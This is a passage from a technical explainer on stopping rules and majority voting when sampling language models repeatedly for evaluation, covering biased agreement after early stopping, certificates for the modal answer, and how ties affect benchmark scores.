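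Checking more often also gives an option more chances to reach the threshold. Suppose the model is evenly split between two options and the threshold is 75%. If the evaluator checks only once, after 20 draws, some option meets the threshold in 4% of runs. Checking after every draw from the fourth to the twentieth raises that to 69% of runs. Most of those runs end at the fourth draw, where a 3–1 split is enough.

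A threshold sets the share of votes an answer needs, not a level of confidence, even with only one check. *How Many Posterior Samples?* (Corlay and Enttsel, 2026) studied a system that generates possible images of a handwritten digit and counts the labels a classifier gives them. With 32 images and a threshold of 70%, a digit needs 23 votes. If its true share is exactly 70%, it gets them about half the time. With 1,024 images, it still passes 51% of the time, because the observed share gets closer to 70% but is about equally likely to fall on either side of it.

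### The agreement at the stop is inflated

Besides affecting which option the evaluator records, the stopping rule biases the agreement, meaning the winner's share of the draws when sampling stops. This bias can be severe even when a wrong winner is very unlikely.

Take a model that is split exactly 50/50 and apply lead-by-two. From a tie, the next two draws either match, which ends the sampling, or differ, which restores the tie. Each happens half the time, so the results are:

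| Draws at the stop | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Winner's share of the draws | 100% | 75% | 66.7% | 62.5% | 60% or less |

In general, a run stops after 2m draws with probability (1/2)^m, and the winner then has m + 1 of the 2m votes, a share of 1/2 + 1/(2m). The average is

Σ (1/2)^m × [1/2 + 1/(2m)] = 0.5 + 0.5 ln 2 ≈ 84.7%, over m = 1, 2, 3, …

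A model that is in effect tossing a coin will always produce a winner under this rule, and the average agreement will be about 85%. An evaluator who saw that figure might reasonably take the model to be fairly sure of its answers. The average is hardly any higher for models that do have a preference:

| Model's true probability for A | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement under lead-by-two | 84.7% | 85.4% | 87.6% | 91.0% | 95.2% |

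Early stopping causes only part of this. The winner's share is always inflated because the evaluator picks the winner after seeing the votes. When the model is evenly split, lead-by-two takes four draws on average. In a fixed vote over four draws, the leading option would hold 68.8% on average. The other 16 points come from stopping when one option happens to be ahead.

*Win Rates at First-Passage Times* (2025) describes the same effect in anyone who plays until reaching a target and then reports their win rate. They reach the target at the end of a good spell, so the win rate they report is too high. Someone who tosses a fair coin until heads are one ahead of tails will report, on average, π/4 or 78.5% heads.

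Early stopping can also bias a figure downwards. In many cancer drug trials, doctors treat a first group of patients and abandon the drug if too few respond. Porcher and Desseaux (2012), in *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?*, explain that this makes the raw response rate too low on average. If the first group's response rate is low by chance, the trial can end before a second group corrects it, whereas a rate that is high by chance can still be corrected because the trial continues.

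An example from Porcher and Desseaux shows why raw shares from different stopping points are hard to compare. The trial stops if at most 8 of the first 24 patients respond, and otherwise treats 39 more. A result of 7 out of 24 (29.2%) is a slightly higher rate than 18 out of 63 (28.6%). But the trial reaches 63 patients only if at least 9 of the first 24 responded, so 18 out of 63 is the better result for the drug under the ordering they describe as recommended for sequential trials.

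### Estimating the model's preferences after an early stop

Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1940s. *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (Haldane, 1945) deals with counting rare things, such as one type of blood cell. Someone who counts 1,000 cells gets an estimate like 20% ± 1.3 for a common type, which is more precise than necessary, or 1% ± 0.31 for a rare one, which is too imprecise to distinguish from 2%. Counting until a set number of the cells of interest have turned up, which is a first-to-k rule that tracks only one option, gives roughly the same relative precision in both cases.

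If sampling stops at the mth success, after n trials, the obvious estimate m/n is too high on average. In *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945), Haldane proved that (m − 1)/(n − 1) is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true frequency. Intuitively, the last trial is always a success, so it carries no information about the frequency and should be left out.

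The difference between the raw and corrected shares matters for the small counts common in model evaluation. If a first-to-three run ends 3–2, the winner's raw share is 3/5, or 60%, and the corrected share is 2/4, or 50%. The difference is negligible for large counts, as Armitage says it is in most practical work. For example, 100 successes in 500 trials give a raw share of 20.0% and a corrected share of 19.8%.

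Other stopping rules need other corrections. *Boundary crossing Random Walks, clinical trials and multinomial sequential estimation* (2011) gives a general method for any number of options, provided the rule is certain to stop eventually. The estimate for A is the fraction of possible draw orders that begin with A, counting only orders that produce the final counts without stopping sooner.

Suppose sampling under the lead-by-two rule ends with A ahead 3–1. The first two draws must have been one A and one B, since two matching answers would have ended it sooner, and the last two must both have been A. Only the sequences ABAA and BAAA fit. One of the two begins with A, so the corrected estimate is 50%, compared with a raw share of 75%. The same reasoning gives 50% for 4–2, 5–3 and every longer run. A 2–0 result gives 100% if A won and 0% if B did.

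These estimates look strange, but they are right on average. A wins 2–0 with probability p², and the run goes past two draws with probability 2pq, so the average estimate is

p² + ½ × 2pq = p² + pq = p(p + q) = p

The method works because the first draw is A with probability p, regardless of the stopping rule. Averaging over the possible orders of the draws keeps the expected value at p and removes some of the noise.

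The correction is mainly helpful when averaging over many questions, since an estimate of 100% after two draws is no use for judging a single one. It also applies only to an option named in advance, such as the right answer. If the evaluator applies it to whichever option won, the estimate for the winner still averages 75% when the model is evenly split. For someone who only wants the single-draw accuracy, it is simpler to score the first draw on each question, which no stopping rule can bias.

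Another approach is to keep sampling until the calculated standard error of the estimate falls to a target. Armitage reports that Anscombe showed in 1953 that this delivers about the target precision in large samples. It can fail badly in small samples because, if the first three draws all agree, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and the evaluator would stop with an estimate of 100%.

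Some statisticians think that stopping rules shouldn't affect the estimate. As Armitage explains, in the likelihood approach, only the probability of the observed data matters. A particular sequence with three As and one B has probability p³q whether the evaluator planned four draws or stopped at a lead of two, so it supports the same conclusions about p. This is consistent with the 85% calculation, which describes how the raw share behaves over many runs. The problem is treating the raw share as the model's probability, and someone who starts from a sensible prior doesn't need to adjust for the rule. If every value of p is equally likely at the start, a 2–0 result gives an estimate of 75%, whether the evaluator fixed the number of draws or stopped at a lead of two.

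### Stopping only when the winner is settled

An evaluator can save draws without affecting the recorded answer by setting a budget and stopping once the remaining draws could not change the winner, as in EMS. Statisticians call this *curtailment*. First-to-k is an example when there are two options.

Li and Li apply the idea to plurality votes with any number of options. Sampling stops when the leader is ahead of every rival by at least the number of draws left, or by one more than that if the rival would win a tie. With four options, a leader can be certain to win well before it has more than half of the budgeted draws. If the votes are 7, 2, 2 and 1 after 12 of 16 draws, the nearest rivals can reach only 6.

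They tested the rule by replaying stored runs of 16 draws from small models:

| | MMLU-Pro | GSM-Symbolic (mathematics problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs replayed | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Settled by the ninth draw | 33.9% | 47.1% |
| Not settled before the last draw | 8.9% | 12.1% |
| Average draws used | 11.46 | 11.16 |
| Draws saved | 28.4% | 30.3% |
| Recorded answers changed | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are guaranteed, whether or not the draws are independent. The rule leaves both right and wrong answers unchanged, so the benchmark score stays the same.

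The guarantee limits the savings to half the budget, because before that point a rival could still overtake even a unanimous leader by winning every remaining draw. The actual saving depends on the margin m. After N draws from a budget of B, the lead is about mN and B − N draws remain. These are equal when N = B/(1 + m), which saves a fraction m/(1 + m) of the budget. For a 60/40 question, m is 0.2 and the saving approaches one sixth. With budgets of 1,024 draws, Li and Li saved 47.1% on easy mathematics problems with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. On the harder MATH problems with the 8-billion-parameter version, the savings levelled off at 15.8%.

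Curtailment can save more samples when the rule can end without accepting an answer. In Corlay and Enttsel's experiment, a digit needed more than 90% of 32 votes, so four votes against it were enough to rule it out. Stopping as soon as the verdict was certain cut the average number of samples needed to identify an image by 62%, from 406 to 154, without changing any decision.

Rules that stop when the leader will *probably* win can save more still, but they sometimes change the answer. Li and Li compared several on 1,200 MMLU-Pro questions with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The 95% rule from Aggarwal and colleagues changed one answer relative to the full 16-draw vote. Stopping when a block of four draws agreed changed six, and a rule based on Bayesian estimates changed 22 and lowered accuracy by 0.75 points. When a model is nearly unanimous, the extra caution of the exact rule is expensive.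 On 100 mathematics problems with Qwen3-14B and a budget of 32, the exact rule omitted 45.1% of the draws and the 95% rule omitted 84.5%, and neither changed an answer. (If time matters more than cost, sending all the requests at once was faster than any of these rules.)

Even exact stopping inflates the winner's share of the draws. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose either of two options, and sampling stops once one option has three votes. The recorded answer always matches the result of a five-draw vote, but the winner's average share is 75.6% when sampling stops, compared with 68.8% if the evaluator completes all five draws.

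## Can a stopping rule guarantee that it has found the model's most common answer?

Stopping once the remaining draws cannot change the winner gives the same result as the full vote, but that result may not be the modal answer, the option the model is most likely to give. If a model gives one option 60% of the time and another 40%, a vote over 21 draws picks the less likely one about 17% of the time. Some stopping rules keep the probability of this error below a limit set in advance, provided that the draws are independent and one option is more likely than every other. The 95% rule from the previous section has no such limit, although its name suggests one.

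### How the 95% rule works

Adaptive-Consistency, a method from Aggarwal and colleagues, uses only the vote counts of the two leading answers, v1 and v2. It starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the leader's true share of the votes between these two. After the draws, the probabilities for this share follow a *Beta distribution*, written Beta(v1 + 1, v2 + 1), which gets narrower as votes accumulate. The evaluator calculates the probability that the share is above one half, which would mean the leader is really ahead. If that probability exceeds 0.95, the evaluator stops, and otherwise draws again, up to a cap of 40.

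Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, write this probability as 1 − I½(v1 + 1, v2 + 1), where I is the regularized incomplete beta function. It is easier to work out by hand as the chance that v1 + v2 + 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most v1 heads. For a 3–0 lead, that is the chance of at most three heads in four tosses, or 15/16.

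| Votes | Probability that the leader is ahead | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 0.938 | Draw again |
| 4–0 | 0.969 | Stop |
| 5–1 | 0.938 | Draw again |
| 6–1 | 0.965 | Stop |
| 7–2 | 0.945 | Draw again |
| 8–2 | 0.967 | Stop |
| 12–5 | 0.952 | Stop |

In 2023, Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 datasets with three models, including GPT-3.5. It needed up to 7.9 times fewer draws than a fixed vote, and average accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. The savings are smaller when the model's answers are more scattered. In tests by Kim and colleagues with a small Llama model, the rule used 49% less computation than a 16-draw vote on grade-school mathematics, but only 17.5% less on GPQA Diamond.

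### Why 0.95 is not a 5% error rate

Suppose a model is evenly split between two options. Its first four answers are identical 12.5% of the time, and the rule then stops and puts the probability that the leader is ahead at 96.9%. In the other 87.5% of runs, the evaluator keeps drawing and checking, and every further check is another chance for a lucky streak to end the run:

| Draws allowed | 4 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
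|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split runs that have stopped | 12.5% | 18.8% | 22.3% | 33.0% | 42.0% |

In all of these runs, the rule gives a probability above 95% that one option is ahead when neither is. If one option is slightly more likely, the rule often stops on the other:

| Model's true split | 55/45 | 60/40 | 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that stop within 40 draws | 48% | 62% | 92% |
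| Stopped runs that record the less likely option | 23% | 9% | 1% |

The 0.95 figure is correct as an average over many questions if the model's true splits are spread evenly from 0/100 to 100/0. The leading answer would then be the model's more common one in at least 95% of the stopped runs, however often the evaluator checked, because the low error rate on lopsided questions would offset the higher rate on close ones. A model's answers to a question are often nearly unanimous, which helps explain why this rule changed only one of 1,200 answers in Li and Li's comparison. But the average doesn't guarantee a 95% chance of finding the more common answer on a particular close question.

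The threshold can be too strict or too lax. In *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026) simulated a model that gives its most common answer 50% of the time and the next most common 20%. With a threshold of 0.95, the rule found the most common answer in 99.5% of 10,000 runs but took 24.6 draws on average. With a threshold of 0.7, it found that answer in only 50.4% of runs. Sampling always stopped after one draw because a single vote already gives a probability of 0.75.

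### A guarantee that holds whenever sampling stops

Repeated checks cause the same problem in clinical trials, where researchers who keep testing their data will eventually find an apparent effect by luck. One solution is an *anytime-valid* guarantee, which limits the probability of an error over the whole run, so the evaluator can check after every draw and stop at any point.

The usual way to build such a guarantee is to imagine a gambler. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on A against B before each draw, staking a fixed fraction λ of the money held at that point. A vote for A multiplies the money by 1 + λ, a vote for B multiplies it by 1 − λ, and any other answer leaves it unchanged. After N_A votes for A and N_B for B, the gambler has

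(1 + λ)^N_A × (1 − λ)^N_B

If A is no more likely than B, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler's money cannot grow on average. A result that Jean Ville published in 1939 then implies that the probability that the gambler *ever* reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, as Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) explain in *Realized versus Population Reliability*. So an evaluator who waits for $20 before declaring A ahead of B will be wrong at most 5% of the time, no matter how many times they check.

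With λ = 0.5, a 4–0 lead is worth only $5.06. The gambler passes $20 at 8–0, or at 10–1 if B gets a single vote. A gambler who bets more aggressively reaches $20 in fewer draws if every vote goes to A, but loses more on each vote for B.

Some of this extra caution is unavoidable. If a model is almost evenly split between two options, the less likely one comes up in all of the first four draws about 6.25% of the time. Any rule that accepts a 4–0 result therefore exceeds a 5% error limit. A rule that meets the limit needs at least five unanimous draws.

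### Sequential tests and certificates

*CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) criticizes Adaptive-Consistency for ignoring the errors that repeated checks add, and instead applies the sequential probability ratio test to the two leading answers. Like the other methods in this section, it assumes that the draws are independent. The test compares the hypothesis that the leader's true share of the two answers' combined votes is exactly 50% with the hypothesis that it is 50.01%. These are so close that, with conventional error settings, one answer would need a lead of more than 14,000 votes.

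To make the test practical, Lee and colleagues require only very weak evidence for it to conclude that no answer dominates. ConSol records the leading answer whichever conclusion the test reaches. The error limit covers only the claim that an answer dominates, so it doesn't apply to answers recorded after the test concludes that none does. ConSol also tests whichever two answers are leading, whereas the classical test fixes the options in advance. It is therefore better seen as a way to save draws than as a guarantee. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o3-mini at its low reasoning setting used 86.2% fewer tokens with ConSol than with a 40-draw vote, and its accuracy was 66.7% instead of 68.2%.

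Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, use the gambler's approach in a rule called the Martingale Majority Certificate. ("Martingale" is the mathematical term for a fair game.) Before each draw, they identify the leader and runner-up from the earlier draws and bet on the next one, because nobody knows in advance which answer will lead. One test compares the leader with the runner-up, and another compares the leader with all the remaining answers combined. Sampling stops when the leader passes both. If the draws are independent and there is a single most likely answer, the probability of recording a different answer is at most the chosen limit.

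Requiring the leader to beat all the other answers combined is stricter than necessary. If a model gives four answers with probabilities of 35%, 25%, 20% and 20%, the first is the most common, but the other three together have 65%. The certificate isn't designed to accept the first answer in this case, however many draws the evaluator takes.

Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, avoid this problem, but the evaluator has to name the answer to be tested before the draws that test it. A few separate pilot draws can supply the name. The method also works for open-ended questions, where an answer that hasn't appeared yet could turn out to be the most common. It divides the permitted error equally among three possible failures. For a 5% limit, sampling stops when both of these conditions hold:

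- The gambler's money, in bets on the named answer against the current runner-up, reaches $60.
- A lower estimate of the named answer's probability is above an upper estimate for any answer not yet seen.

The upper estimate for an unseen answer is still about 35% after 12 draws and about 12% after 50. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator could skip this estimate because all the rivals are known. They would only need to bet on the named option against each of the others separately and stop when every bet has reached $20. With λ = 0.5, that takes eight unanimous draws.

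Ota and colleagues tested the method on ER-REASON, a set of emergency-room cases. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, it certified the named answer at least 98% of the time and took about 12 draws on average. To check the error limit, they also deliberately named the runner-up. The highest false certification rate among the methods they tried was 5.2%, within chance variation of the 5% limit. In a simulation meant to resemble a language model's scattered answers, CITE certified the modal answer within 512 draws in 93.2% of runs. The Martingale Majority Certificate did so in at most 0.2% of runs, even with 2,048 draws.

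### Learning from earlier questions

Huang and colleagues instead assume that the evaluator knows roughly how concentrated the model's answers are, for example from earlier questions, but not which answer is most common. Their rule calculates the probability that the answer leading so far is the model's most common one, and stops sampling when this probability is high enough.

Using every answer's count in the calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible answers grows. Huang and colleagues prove that counting only the leader, the runner-up and all other answers combined is just as efficient as using every count when the evaluator knows the exact shape of the distribution and sets a very strict error target. The runner-up's count matters because the leader's share alone can be ambiguous. Suppose the top two answers had 51% and 10% on one earlier question, and 49% and 48%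 on another. On a new question, a leader with half the votes would fit either pattern, but a runner-up with a tenth of the votes would fit only the first.

In their simulation, this rule found the modal answer in 96.4% of runs at a threshold of 0.95. It used 12.4 draws on average, about half as many as the Beta rule. They also replayed stored answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used 70% of the questions to learn the typical shapes and tested the rule on the rest. For GPT-4o mini, the rule stopped after one draw on every test question, and that draw was the modal answer on 96.9% of them, which met the 95% target.

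If a single draw can meet the target, the target is clearly an average over questions. The rule relies on the model answering most questions consistently, and when the model is evenly split on a question, a single draw is no more reliable than a coin toss. Huang and colleagues also leave open how well the rule works when earlier questions are a poor guide to new ones.

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, use another Bayesian rule with an even weaker guarantee. They prove that it finds the most common answer if both the cap on draws and the required strength of evidence grow without limit. In tests of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on 500 mathematics problems, the rule matched the accuracy of a fixed ten-draw vote with an average of three draws per question, and that of a fixed 100-draw vote with about ten.

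### What a guarantee costs

The number of draws depends mainly on the margin between the top two options. The cheapest case is one where the evaluator knows how large the split is but not which option is ahead. With two options, the best rule is then lead-by-k. Huang and colleagues give the lead it needs as the logarithm of (1 − ε)/ε divided by the logarithm of p/(1 − p), rounded up, where ε is the error limit and p is the larger probability. For a 5% limit, the average number of draws follows from the formula in the previous section:

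| True split | Margin | Required lead | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 80 points | 2 | 2.4 |
| 70/30 | 40 points | 4 | 9.3 |
| 60/40 | 20 points | 8 | 37 |
| 55/45 | 10 points | 15 | 136 |
| 51/49 | 2 points | 74 | 3,336 |

For close questions, the number of draws needed is roughly proportional to one over the square of the margin. After n draws, the more likely option leads by n times the margin on average, but chance typically moves the lead up or down by about the square root of n. Halving the margin halves the average lead, so it takes four times as many draws for the lead to stand out equally clearly from the noise. In the table, cutting the margin from 10 points to 2 multiplies the draws by about 25.

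Cordero-Encinar and Duncan derive a similar relation for votes with a fixed number of draws. If there are k options and the margin is m, the vote finds the modal answer with probability at least 1 − ε after

n = (2 / m²) × ln((k − 1) / ε)

draws. With four options and a 5% limit, that is 205 draws for a margin of 20 points and 819 for 10 points. These numbers are always sufficient but often more than necessary. An evaluator also can't use the formula directly, because the margin is unknown before sampling.

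The number of draws needed to separate the top two answers depends on their combined share as well as the margin between them, because draws that go to other answers add no noise to the comparison. Separating an answer with 15% from one with 5% takes roughly a fifth as many draws as separating 55% from 45%, although both margins are 10 points.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) derives a stopping rule with a 5% error limit that holds for any number of possible answers. The rule cannot stop before the 53rd draw, even if every answer is the same. Mouzouni's experiments allowed only 20 draws per question, so the rule never stopped early. Another version can stop after nine draws, but without the guarantee.

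The figure of 53 is specific to that rule, which relies on a very general bound. The betting rules above can certify a unanimous model in about a dozen draws or fewer. But on close questions, no rule with a 5% limit will usually finish within 20 draws. A 60/40 split takes 37 on average, even in the table's idealized case. With few draws, an evaluator can therefore certify the questions on which the model is nearly unanimous, but a plain vote rarely misses the model's most common answer on those questions anyway.

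The limit also applies to each question separately. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a 5% limit allows up to 50 wrong certificates on average. Keeping that average to at most one would require a limit of 0.1% per question. The gambler would then have to reach $1,000 instead of $20. With λ = 0.5, that takes 18 unanimous draws instead of eight.

### A certified answer can still be wrong

A certificate describes only the model's answer distribution, because the calculation doesn't use the answer key. Mouzouni took up to 20 draws per question from GPT-4.1 on MMLU. The most frequent answer in ten draws was right on 79.8% of the test questions. On 15.2%, the right answer didn't appear once in 20 draws. A certificate for any of those questions would almost certainly certify a wrong answer, and more draws would only strengthen it.

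Finding the most common answer more reliably doesn't always raise accuracy. Across the three models that Huang and colleagues tested on CommonsenseQA, the most common answer was right 87.6% of the time, and one of the two most common answers was right 93.3% of the time, so a rule that sometimes stops on the second most common answer will sometimes be right by accident. With a threshold of 0.99, the Bayesian rule found the most common answer of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model slightly less often than the Beta rule did, but its accuracy was higher, at 88.1% compared with 87.6%. For the largest Llama model, the Bayesian rule's accuracy was lower, at 89.3% compared with 90.0%.

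Strong agreement can be a poor sign of correctness, so an evaluator needs questions with known answers to find out how often the model's most common answer is right. Mouzouni's estimates from a sample of such questions include 94.6% for GPT-4.1 on grade-school mathematics and 66.5% for the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU.

### When the draws are not independent

The assumptions behind these guarantees hold when each answer comes from a separate request with a fresh context. However, some systems save computation by generating the beginning of the reasoning once and sampling several continuations from it, so the answers share any mistakes in that beginning.

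Suppose that 60% of a model's possible openings almost always lead to A and the other 40% almost always lead to B, so A is the most common answer. If the evaluator generates one opening and samples 50 continuations from it, nearly all of them will agree, and in about 40% of runs the stopping rule will certify B. Sampling more continuations doesn't help, because they all start from the same opening.

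Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe call this the difference between *realized* and *population* reliability. In the example, the certificate is right about the opening the model happened to produce (the realized claim) but wrong about the model's behaviour over all openings (the population claim). They prove that a standard betting certificate keeps its error limit only for the realized claim. They did not measure how strongly shared openings correlate real models' answers, so the size of this problem in practice is unknown.

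In their experiments, they instead studied the related mistake of using certificates for individual questions to make a claim about a whole benchmark. They took 30 independent answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 on each of 150 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. They used ten pilot answers to pick the leading answer and the other 20 to test whether the model gave it more than half the time. With a 5% error limit, the test certified the leading answer on 24% of the problems. Averaged over all 150 problems, though, the leading answer made up only about 42% of the test answers.

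The individual certificates were probably sound, since none went to any of the 101 problems on which the selected answer received half the test draws or fewer. But they don't show that the model is consistent on AIME in general. On grade-school mathematics, the same model was almost always unanimous, so reading the certificates as describing individual problems or the model in general led to the same conclusion.

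Answers to the same question resemble each other more than answers to different questions, so repeated draws also provide limited information about a benchmark average. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe estimated this correlation on AIME at 0.48. If the correlation is ρ, n draws on one question are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent draws for estimating the average. At 0.48, 30 draws are equivalent to about two. With a fixed total number of draws, the most precise way to estimate the average is to draw once on each of as many questions as possible.

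## What happens to the score when no option dominates?

A rule with a limited number of draws will leave some questions without a winner, because the top options tie or none of them gets enough votes. The evaluator still has to decide how those questions affect the score. They can count them as wrong, leave them out, pick one of the tied options, give credit if the right answer is among the tied options, or ask again. (They can also fall back on greedy decoding, as Google did when it evaluated Gemini.)

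### One question, five scores

On a hypothetical question with three options, a model picks the right one 40% of the time and the wrong ones 35% and 25% of the time. The evaluator asks twice, stops if the answers match, and otherwise asks once more. The right option gets two votes in 35.2% of runs, and a wrong option gets two in 43.8%. In the other 21%, all three answers differ.

| Treatment of three different answers | Score | What the score measures |
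|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 35.2% | How often the model gives the right answer at least twice in three draws |
| Pick one at random | 42.2% | How often a system that must answer after three draws is right |
| Draw again | 43.6% | How often the right answer is the first to get two votes |
| Leave out | 44.6% | How often the winner is right when there is one |
| Credit any tie that includes the right answer | 56.2% | How often the right answer is among the most frequent ones |

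A single answer is right 40% of the time, so resampling can make the model look better or worse depending on how the evaluator handles questions where no option dominates.

Counting splits as wrong lowers the score here because the right answer needs two of the three votes, however scattered the wrong answers are. If each answer has probability q of being right, the chance of that is 3q² − 2q³, the same as for a question with two options. The rule therefore lowers the score on every question that the model gets right less than half the time. It removes most of the advantage a right answer has in a plurality vote when the errors are spread out. Random guessing among five options would score 10.4% instead of 20%.

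A fourth draw always breaks the tie in this example, since it has to match one of the three earlier answers. The fourth draw is right 40% of the time, compared with a third of the time for a random pick from the three. With five options, the evaluator might need as many as six draws.

The scores in the table span 21 points, which equals the share of runs in which no option dominated. In general, the choice of treatment can't move a score by more than that share, so it matters little for a model that gives the same answer nearly every time. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) took five answers per question from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and three other models on a 77-question law school admission test. All five answers matched on 94.8% to 97.4% of the questions, depending on the model.

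### Three different answers on a medical exam

In *Influence of Model Evolution and System Roles on ChatGPT's Performance*, Ming, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied this rule to 600 questions from China's 2022 medical licensing exam. They asked ChatGPT each question twice, and a third time if the answers differed. An answer given twice became the "joint response", and three different answers counted as wrong. They repeated the test after telling the model to act as a specialist in the relevant field.

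| | First answer | Second answer | Average of the two | Joint response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0% | 50.5% | 52.3% | 50.3% |
| GPT-3.5 as specialist | 55.3% | 51.7% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4 | 72.7% | 71.0% | 71.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4 as specialist | 73.0% | 74.7% | 73.8% | 72.8% |

Without the specialist role, GPT-3.5 scored 3.7 points lower on the joint response than on its first answer, while GPT-4 scored almost the same on both. But GPT-3.5's second answers were also worse than its first, so the average of the two scores is a better estimate of its single-draw accuracy. The joint response scored only two points below that average.

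According to the published totals, GPT-3.5 got both of its first two answers right on 255 questions and exactly one of them right on 117. Since 302 joint responses were right, the third answer must have been right on 47 of those 117 questions, or 40%, compared with an average of 50% for the first two answers. For GPT-4, the third answer was right on 31 of 54 such questions, or 57%.

On the other 70 of GPT-3.5's 117 questions, the third answer either repeated the earlier wrong one or was a different wrong one. Ming and colleagues don't report how often each happened. If all 70 were three-way splits, picking one of the three answers at random would have added about 23 right answers, or 3.9 points. If none were, it would have added nothing. The rule may therefore have caused anywhere from none to all of the decline.

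The answers were not independent draws either. Ming and colleagues entered several questions in the same chat, five to eight at a time for the most common types, so earlier questions could influence later answers. They also varied the wording of the prompts slightly. The effect of the joint response changes direction between settings, and much of it could be noise. This effect doesn't change the main result, since GPT-4 passed the 60% mark on every measure and GPT-3.5 on none.

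Ming and colleagues considered the first answer the better test of whether ChatGPT would pass the exam as a student, and the joint response a better guide to its potential in medical education. This distinction is sensible because a student sits the exam once.

Abdullahi, Singh and Eickhoff (2024), in *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance*, also counted three different answers as a failure, reasoning that the model was unsure. However, they asked for each diagnosis in three formats: an open question, a multiple-choice question and a list to rank. The answers could differ because of the format as well as by chance, so a score of zero partly measures the model's sensitivity to question format.

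### Giving credit for ties

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) scored ties more generously in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, the conference version of their ten-draw study. If a model didn't answer a question consistently (the same option at least nine times), they still credited it when the right answer was its most frequent answer or tied for most frequent.

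The resulting figures for one small and one larger model on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, are very different (both at temperature 1.0):

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of single answers | 42.8% | 80.5% |
| Ten draws, with credit for ties | 57% | 80% |
| Accuracy on questions answered consistently | 94% | 83% |
| Share of questions answered consistently | 11% | 94% |
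| Score if all other questions count as wrong | 10% | 78% |

Someone who asks the small model each question once should expect 42.8% accuracy. The 57% is higher because the right answer often wins the vote when the wrong answers are scattered, and because ties count in the model's favour. The published figures don't separate these effects. The 94% applies only to the few questions on which the model almost always gives the same answer, most of which are easy for it.

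Counting a tie as correct when it includes the right answer can raise the score substantially. If a model guessed at random among four options, ten draws would produce a tie for first place on 28% of questions. The right answer would be first or tied for first on 33.6% of questions, but breaking ties at random would give a score of 25%.

The larger model rarely changes its answer, so nearly every question has a clear winning answer, and scores based on averages, votes or consistent answers are similar. Most of its errors are consistent. It gave the same wrong answer at least nine times out of ten on 16% of the questions.

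Ties also become rarer with more draws. On a two-option question with a 60/40 split, the vote is tied 48% of the time after two draws, 20% after ten and 4% after 50. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) used 50 draws and broke ties by choosing the lowest-numbered option. Switching to random tie-breaking changed its main measure by at most 0.009. With few draws, a fixed order could matter more, because a tied answer is scored as correct whenever the right option comes before the one it is tied with.

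### Accuracy means little without coverage

If Pinhanez and colleagues had ranked the two models only by accuracy on consistent answers, the 8-billion-parameter model would have beaten the 70-billion-parameter one by 94% to 83%. But the smaller model answered only 11% of the questions consistently, compared with 94% for the larger model.

Raising the temperature can produce the same illusion within one model. When the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy fell from 59.0% to 42.8%, but its accuracy on consistent answers rose from 81% to 94%. The extra randomness left only the most stable answers in the consistent group, which shrank from 53% to 11% of the questions.

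Chance also partly determines which questions fall in that group. A model that chooses one option 80% of the time will choose it at least nine times in 38% of ten-draw runs.

Requiring more agreement therefore involves a trade-off. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proves that raising the number of votes needed can never increase the share of all questions answered correctly. Any option that wins under a stricter rule would also have won under a looser one, so the stricter rule can only remove answers. But the answers that remain can be more accurate. In a test where an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model extracted the severity of a heart valve leak from surgical reports, stricter thresholds raised their accuracy from 70% to 93%.

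Strict thresholds can also lower accuracy, because they favour the model's most common answer even when it is wrong. If a model is right 40% of the time on a two-option question, three draws are all correct in 6.4% of runs and all wrong in 21.6%. Accepting only unanimous results would give an accuracy of 23%, compared with 40% for one draw. Pinhanez and colleagues found a similar drop with BioMistral-7B, a medical model, on the medical benchmark MedQA at temperature 0.7. Its single answers were right 32.9% of the time, but it was right on only 20% of the questions that it answered consistently, which made up 34% of the total.

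BARS, the rule that Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, can decline a question outright. It estimates the margin between the leading answers and declines if the remaining draws look too few to establish which one is ahead. Liu and colleagues tested it on 80 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and at most 16 draws per problem. (This was a practical version of the rule, without the formal error guarantee.)

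| | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Problems answered | 40 of 80 | 65 of 80 |
| Accuracy on answered problems | 82.5% | 93.8% |
| Accuracy of a 16-draw vote on all problems | 73.8% | 88.8% |
| Declined problems that the vote got right | 26 of 40 | 10 of 15 |
| Score if declined problems count as wrong | 41.2% | 76.2% |

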